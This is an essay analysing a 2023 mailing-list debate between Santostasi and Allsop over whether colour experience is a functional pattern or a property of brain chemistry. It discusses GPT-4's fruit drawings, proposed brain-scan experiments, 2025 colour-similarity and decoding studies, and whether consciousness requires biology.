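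The delay is good evidence for this. If serotonin simply were happiness, patients should feel better as soon as they had more of it. The variety of drugs is much weaker evidence, since different SSRIs all act on serotonin. Doctors can substitute one drug for another, but that doesn't show that the brain could substitute another chemical for serotonin. Mood also may not be a good guide to colour, because a mood builds up over weeks, while a spot on a screen can turn from red to green in a moment.

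Santostasi had more confidence in prostheses. He cited Theodore Berger's memory prosthesis, an implant that represents nerve connections digitally and, as far as he knew, contains no neurotransmitters. He had also sent the list a report on a wireless visual implant from the Illinois Institute of Technology. Its developer, Philip Troyk, describes "bypassing the eye and optic nerve" and sending signals straight to the visual cortex. Santostasi pointed out that nobody in the report mentions glutamate or a redness quality.

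That last point is weak, because engineers who want to restore sight have no reason to discuss theories of qualia, and Allsop had been complaining for weeks that scientists ignore the subject. Santostasi's list also included Meta's "artificial visual cortex" for robots and a transparent electronic device that mimics primitive functions of the visual cortex. These show that machines can do some of the work of vision, but he and Allsop were arguing about whether such machines have any experience.

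Implants in people are better evidence, because a person can report what they see. A working visual implant shows that visual experience doesn't require an eye or an optic nerve. But the implant sends its signals to living cortex, where nerve cells still release glutamate. Allsop already uses his signal inverter to place redness somewhere after the optic nerve, so he would expect the implant to work. The same is true of a memory implant, which also passes its signals to living cells.

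An implant would threaten Allsop's theory only if it replaced the tissue that he thinks has redness and the patient noticed no difference. This is the neural substitution argument again. In 2022 Allsop told Resch that the argument assumes that nerve cells do nothing more than the logic gates in a computer do, and that the substitution would succeed. Existing prostheses make it a little more plausible that silicon can take over some of the brain's work, but they don't establish either assumption for the cells that matter to redness.

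### What physics leaves out

Santostasi opened his message of 26 April by quoting a passage in which Resch wrote that physics describes only how things behave. Santostasi added that he had tried to explain this idea to Allsop many times. His examples were mass and the electron. The formula F=ma relates an object's mass to the force on it and its acceleration, which lets physicists compare masses but doesn't tell them what mass is. Physicists also know an electron only through its interactions, and Santostasi thought that interactions were all anyone needed to describe reality.

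Santostasi applied the same reasoning to the brain, which receives a signal that a certain kind of interaction is happening somewhere. His answer to the question of what is interacting was "It doesn't matter and we cannot know", because the only way to find out would be to interact with it again.

Santostasi asserted in the same message that glutamate has no intrinsic redness. But if nobody can know what things are apart from their interactions, nobody can know that. His argument from physics supports only the claim that no experiment will reveal such a quality except through its effects.

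Russellian monists accept Resch's premise about physics and conclude that matter also has an inner nature, which accounts for experience. The neuroscientist Christof Koch describes the puzzle that makes this view attractive in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Christof Koch*. Consciousness appears nowhere in the equations of quantum mechanics, the periodic table or the genetic code, yet he wakes up every morning to a world of experiences. The philosopher Philip Goff, introduced in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Philip Goff* as a panpsychist, thinks that consciousness is a fundamental feature of all matter.

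Allsop had already replied similarly to Resch, in a message quoted beneath Santostasi's. He agreed that observing things from outside doesn't reveal what they are, but said that people "also have subjective access to physics". In his view, a person who experiences redness is directly aware of what some piece of the brain is like.

This reply blocks the conclusion that behaviour is all there is, but it gives less support to the idea that one chemical has redness and another greenness. Glutamate and glycine are both made of carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen and oxygen, in different amounts and arrangements. If inner natures belong to atoms or smaller particles, the difference between redness and greenness would depend at least partly on how those parts are arranged, which is much closer to what Santostasi believed. Allsop could say that whole molecules have qualities that their atoms lack, but he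 would need a further reason to think so.

### GPT-4's apple and pear

Santostasi thought that language worked the same way as physics. Swobe had argued that words mean nothing to a language model because it has no access to the things they stand for. Santostasi replied on 13 April that there are 7,500 varieties of apple, in different sizes and colours, so no single object gives the word its meaning. Words such as "love" and "dragon" do not refer to any physical object. People know an apple by how its size compares with other things and how its parts fit together, and a program can learn such relations from text.

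To demonstrate this, he had GPT-4 draw fruit by writing code. It drew the apple as a red circle with a radius of 40 units, plus a stem and a leaf. For the pear, it kept the stem and leaf but replaced the circle with a light green outline made of two curves. When Santostasi asked how it had told the two fruits apart, GPT-4 answered that the apple was round and the pear had a narrow top and a wide bottom. He took this as proof that a system can grasp meanings through relations alone, since the fruits could just as well have come from a fictional world.

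GPT-4 described a pear correctly in words, but its code draws a different shape. The two curves meet in a point at the top and again at the bottom. The shape is 70 units tall and only 20 wide, and it is widest slightly above the middle, so it looks more like a willow leaf than a pear. GPT-4 did make it much narrower than the apple. This is mixed evidence of understanding, and it concerns a model from early 2023 that later models have long since surpassed.

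A perfect drawing would have been better evidence that GPT-4 understood shapes, but it would not have been evidence about whether GPT-4 experienced redness. GPT-4 coloured its apple by writing the word "red" in the code, and a web browser turned that word into light on Santostasi's screen. A system that experienced redness, greenness or nothing at all could have written the same code.

A model's statements about itself have a similar weakness. In an exchange with Resch (2023), in *Bard (i.e. LaMDA) admits it isn't sentient*, Swobe argued that language models sound like conscious individuals only because they were trained on so much text by such individuals. An essay in Scientific American treats fluent language as a "marker" of consciousness, a reason to investigate but not enough to settle the question.

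Santostasi wrote that GPT-4 makes sense of the world, that relations are enough for meaning, and that language models can process language, which he called one of the most fundamental hallmarks of humanity. These claims are about understanding, and in his messages of 10, 13, 14, 24 and 26 April he did not claim that language models are conscious. Swobe accused him of a "zealous belief that language models have consciousness". Santostasi answered with more about apples and neither accepted nor rejected the accusation.

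His theory also doesn't commit him to saying that GPT-4 is conscious. If an experience is a particular pattern of activity, a system could be very good at language without ever running that pattern, and a system that can't talk might run it. Functionalist theories can have surprising results like this. *AI and Consciousness* recounts that the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and two collaborators argued in 2017 that self-driving cars could be conscious with a few straightforward changes. Santostasi's view implies that a computer could experience red if it ran the right pattern. But he never identified that pattern beyond his toy example, and he offered no evidence that GPT-4 was running it.

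## The tests each side proposed and why they did not agree

On 10 April 2023 Santostasi proposed a laboratory experiment to look for such a pattern. He was replying to Allsop, who had asked him less than an hour earlier about a case in which researchers had models of Santostasi's redness and greenness. If a second person looked at something red and their brain matched the model of greenness, could the researchers know that this person's redness was like Santostasi's greenness? Allsop thought that he and Santostasi were saying "exactly the same thing".

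### A thousand viewers and an outlier

In the plan, researchers would show 1,000 people a large red square, then a green one, and record their brain activity each time. Santostasi wanted both fMRI, which tracks blood flow, and EEG, which picks up brain waves, plus neurotransmitter levels and the activity of single nerve cells if he could get them. A neural network would then learn which recordings go with which colour.

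To picture the result, he supposed that brain region A responds mostly to red and region B mostly to green. Each viewing becomes a dot on a graph, with activity in A on one axis and in B on the other. He expected the dots to form two clusters that might overlap a little. The researchers could then scan new people, guess which colour each person was seeing from the position of the dot, and calculate how likely the guess was to be right.

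Then "subject 1359" looks at the red square and his dot lands deep in the green cluster. Santostasi would suspect the equipment, recalibrate it and repeat the scan. If the result held up, he thought some rare condition might have wired this brain so that it "translates" red into a green pattern. He admitted that scientists usually discard such outliers because they care more about averages, but he thought it was valid to study one.

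This nearly answers Allsop's question with a yes. If an experience is a pattern of activity, subject 1359 sees the red square as other people see the green one, which would make him a real-life Anna. But Santostasi described only the man's brain and never said what he experiences.

The researchers would also need to show subject 1359 the green square. If his dot moved to the red cluster, his brain would have swapped the two responses. If it stayed where it was, he might just be colour-blind.

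Even a complete swap could divide functionalists. Subject 1359 presumably calls the square red and stops at red lights, so activity in region B plays the same role for him as activity in region A does for everyone else. Someone who defines experiences by their causes and effects could conclude that he experiences redness, but someone who identifies redness with a particular firing pattern, as Santostasi did in his toy neural code, should conclude that he experiences greenness. On this point, Santostasi's view is closer to Allsop's than to the functionalism that defines experiences by their causes and effects.

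### Redness without glutamate

Allsop had proposed his own test a few hours earlier. He wrote that if someone experiences redness when no glutamate is present, the glutamate hypothesis is false, and researchers should move on to other candidates, at any level, until they find the right one. Santostasi's list of measurements included neurotransmitters, so one laboratory could in principle look for both men's candidates at once.

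The hard part is establishing that the person is experiencing redness. Saying "red" isn't enough, because Anna says that too. A brain scan can't show this either unless the researchers already know which brain state is redness, which is what they are trying to find out.

A better design would compare two experiences within one person. Researchers could change the chemistry only in the part of the cortex that handles the left half of the visual field, then ask whether both halves of a plain red screen look the same. The person would only have to notice a difference, not name a quality. If both halves looked the same, that would count heavily against the glutamate hypothesis. But the test would still rely on a report, and a determined defender could say that the left half had lost its redness without the person being able to tell. Allsop gave a similar answer to neural substitution in 2025.

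Allsop's test also works in only one direction. The glutamate at work when people look at grass ought to count against the hypothesis too, but he could reply that this glutamate has redness that the brain hasn't bound into the person's experience. To test that reply, researchers would need an independent way to detect binding.

### Two colour studies from 2025

*Is my “red” your “red”?* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2025) compared people's experiences of colour through their judgements of similarity. The researchers recruited 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with atypical colour vision, most of them probably red-green colour-blind. Participants rated how different the two colours looked in pairs drawn from a set of 93. The researchers then pooled the answers of 128 people at a time to estimate how different every pair of the 93 colours looked to that group.

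The researchers then used a computer to match one group's colours to another's from these distances alone, without colour labels. The task is like matching two maps of the same country with the town names erased. They repeated each comparison with 20 random pairs of groups and checked how often the computer matched a colour to the same colour in the other group.

| Groups compared | Correct colour was the best match | Correct colour was in the top five |
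|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 94% |
| Atypical with atypical | 57% | 95% |
| Typical with atypical | 3.8% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 5.4% |

So people with typical vision share a structure distinctive enough for a computer to identify many colours from their relations to one another alone. The matching in the third row failed even though the two kinds of group gave fairly similar ratings overall, with a correlation of 0.66 in the pair the paper shows in detail. The researchers think it probably failed because reds and greens lie close together for the colour-blind groups.

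This is some evidence against a widespread swap of red and green. If everyone in one group had Anna's inversion, the computer might well have matched their red to the other group's green. But one person with it among 128 would go unnoticed in the average, as subject 1359 does in most studies. Each participant rated at most 162 of the 4,371 possible pairs, and the researchers estimate they would need more than 4,000 ratings from a single person to compare individuals.

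A matching structure also doesn't guarantee matching qualities. Kawakita and colleagues call it necessary but not sufficient for two people to have the same experiences. Allen argues in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken* that a person who sees red differently from someone else could also see every other colour differently, leaving the overall structure the same.

Language models provide another reason for caution. The same method can match the colour judgements of recent models to those of people with typical vision, but Kawakita and colleagues don't conclude that the models have qualia. In *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, GPT-4's colours matched those of colour-blind participants only 1.08% of the time, so its judgements specifically resembled those of people with typical vision. A functionalist can point out that similarity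 judgements are only a small part of what colour vision does, and that a model can share them with humans while still being far from sharing the whole functional organisation.

It is also uncertain how much such judgements reveal about experience. Discussing a related study of children, Bosten and Franklin (2025) point out in *Do color similarity judgments vary with age* that models of basic colour signals can account for similarity ratings well. Differences anywhere from the eye's light-sensitive cells to the cortex could change the ratings, so the task can't isolate whatever is specific to qualia.

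Michael Bannert and Andreas Bartels ran an experiment closer to Santostasi's, with 15 viewers instead of 1,000. According to Dolan (2025), in *Neuroscientists can now predict what color you’re seeing*, they first scanned people watching a black-and-white checkerboard pattern move across their visual field. A computer calculated from these scans how activity in one brain corresponds to activity in another. The participants then watched expanding rings in red, green or yellow, at two levels of brightness. A program trained on other people's brain responses to the rings identified the colour a new person was seeing significantly more often than chance.

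Bannert and Bartels first aligned the volunteers' brains without using colour, which Bartels explains in the University of Tübingen's *Signals from the brain reveal what color a person is seeing* (2025) was to avoid biasing the results. They then tested each volunteer with a decoder trained on other people. This method also answers Allsop's complaint about decoders trained on each volunteer's own responses, because someone whose brain swapped red and green should have produced a run of wrong guesses.

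The program's success is weak evidence of which brain activity is responsible for redness. It worked partly because colour preferences vary across the brain's map of the visual field. For example, some areas near the centre of gaze respond more to yellow, while areas further out respond more to red or green. These differences help a program tell the colours apart, but they may have nothing to do with how red looks. Technology Networks' *Do we all see red the same way* also points out that fMRI measures activity over millimetres of tissue and can miss finer detail. Bannert told Dolan that the relation between brain activity and conscious experience "may still differ wildly across people".

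LaForge posted the colour-similarity study in June 2025. Allsop thanked him and said that a system with only words could model colour qualities but couldn't know what the words represent unless it experienced the qualities first hand. The study neither contradicts nor supports this, since the researchers measured only structure.

### Asking functionalists for a falsification

In April 2023, the two men had stopped discussing subject 1359 and were arguing about whose theory was scientific. On 23 April Allsop asked how a functionalist would "demonstrate, or falsify" claims about colour qualities. He said he had looked for an answer and found only functionalists telling him they didn't need one. He proposed plugging things into the brain until researchers found what has redness.

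Santostasi replied that he had already answered several times. He repeated his point about aerodynamics and feathers, listed studies of artificial vision and asked, "What else do you need in terms of demonstration?"

Allsop needed an example of a result that would change Santostasi's mind, and a list of successes doesn't provide one. Such a result is hard to think of, because each theory can be defended against the result that seemed most likely to refute it. Suppose surgeons replace part of someone's visual cortex with electronics and the patient says that strawberries now look grey. A functionalist can say that the electronics failed to do everything the tissue did, since the patient is now saying different things. If the patient reports no change, Allsop can say, as he did in 2025, that the redness has gone.

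More specific claims are easier to test. Santostasi could propose that a certain pattern in region A is redness. He had already suggested stimulating the relevant areas, just as he had altered slow waves to see whether memory changed. If the stimulation produced the pattern and people reported no red, that would count against the proposal. The glutamate hypothesis could fail in a similar way. Neither failure would refute the general theory behind the proposal, because Santostasi could suggest another pattern and Allsop another material.

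### An inversion only God could detect

On 24 April Allsop made his position harder to test. He asked the list to consider, from God's point of view, an inversion in which engineers had also remapped all of the person's memories and associations, so the person could never notice it. They would describe their redness differently from other people only if God told them about the inversion.

Allsop then predicted that future researchers would be able to detect the inversion too, by reading minds or connecting brains with "neural ponytails". If the inverted person had glycine where others had glutamate, researchers could certainly find that. But Santostasi could accept the chemical difference and deny that it changed the experience, and the researchers would have no all-knowing God to settle the question. A neural ponytail would only give them another report, from someone whose own brain might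 have changed the signal.

Two days later, Allsop summed up the dispute as a difference in values. He thought Santostasi had captured it "brilliantly" by remarking that he cared only about "the association", not how it feels to experience redness. The only known source for the remark is Allsop's quotation, in which he inserted the word "functionalists" after "I". By adding that word, Allsop presented Santostasi's description of his own interests as the position of functionalists in general, though a scientist can choose to study associations without holding any theory about what redness is.

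Allsop quickly accepted Resch's correction that functionalists don't deny qualia. In his next summary, he thanked Santostasi for saying explicitly that subjective qualities exist and described the disagreement as one between "falsifiable predictions" about the nature of those qualities. This summary was much better, but as on 23 April, there was still no prediction that both sides would accept as a test.

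### Why the argument went in circles

Santostasi and Allsop expected different things from an explanation of redness. Santostasi thought researchers understand redness when they know which relations are essential to it and can use them to predict and reproduce it. Allsop also wanted to know what the experience is like and to be able to determine whether two people's experiences are the same. They could therefore both have welcomed the experiment with 1,000 viewers but disagreed about what it had found. Santostasi would have seen the result as a model of redness, while Allsop would have seen it as a clue to which physical thing has the redness quality and would have wanted to identify that thing.

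The two sides also understood some words differently. When Resch spoke of "the verbs not the nouns", Allsop took the verb to be "pick", as in picking a strawberry, and asked what picking had to do with what redness is like. But Resch meant everything the parts of a brain do to each other, most of which nobody can see from outside. On 18 April Allsop apologised for always being tempted to add the word "physical", and Resch replied that they still needed to explore what it meant, and whether physics was only relationships or only information.

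Clearer definitions would have helped, but each man also relied on a premise that the other rejected. Santostasi assumed that people can know a thing only through its interactions, so a quality beyond those interactions had no place in science. Allsop assumed that people know the quality of their own experience directly, so he thought Santostasi was leaving out what they were trying to explain. He wanted experiments to include this "subjective access", which no experiment could provide if Santostasi's premise was true.

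Santostasi and Allsop had no agreed way to tell whether someone's redness had changed when their behaviour had not. In May, on another mailing list, Resch told a different opponent that their conversation would go in circles until the opponent presented a theory of consciousness. He said the same conversation had just taken place on extropy-chat, with the same outcome. His explanation doesn't fit Allsop, who had a theory and had been offering it for years.

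### What could show that consciousness requires biology

Even if experiments showed that redness accompanies one particular brain state in every human, that wouldn't settle whether an AI could be conscious, as Saad (2024) explains in *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*. The brain state might always occur together with a certain function, and the function alone might be enough. An AI might also be conscious because of some state of silicon that no human can have.

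Saad suggests that researchers concentrate on what he calls the biological requirement, the claim that, given the laws of nature, any experience requires a biological state. Allsop's theory doesn't imply this, because someone could make glutamate in a factory and put it in a machine. Allsop also expects engineers to build conscious devices one day. Saad also distinguishes which experiences someone has from whether they are conscious at all. A chemical could determine whether Paul experiences redness or greenness without being necessary for experience in general.

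Evidence about the processes that consciousness needs would be more useful. One of Saad's examples is recurrent processing, in which signals loop back to earlier stages of a network. Suppose researchers found that consciousness requires a certain kind of recurrent processing, and that only brains and AI systems that emulate brains have it. That would link consciousness more closely to biology but improve the prospects for conscious AI, because emulations would meet the requirement. Researchers might instead find that consciousness is associated with a way of integrating information that doesn't require biology but that AI systems can't have. That would weaken the link to biology and make conscious AI less likely.

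Saad allows that researchers might first use correlations to support a scientific theory of consciousness, then rely on philosophical arguments to choose between a version that requires nerve cells and one that requires only their function. He also describes a hybrid view that partly supports both Santostasi and Allsop. On this view, function determines the structure of experience, such as which colours seem similar, while a biological factor determines which qualities fill that structure. Anna and Paul could then give identical answers in a colour-similarity study and still experience strawberries differently. A computer with the same structure would have no experience at all, because it would lack the biological factor that supplies the qualities.
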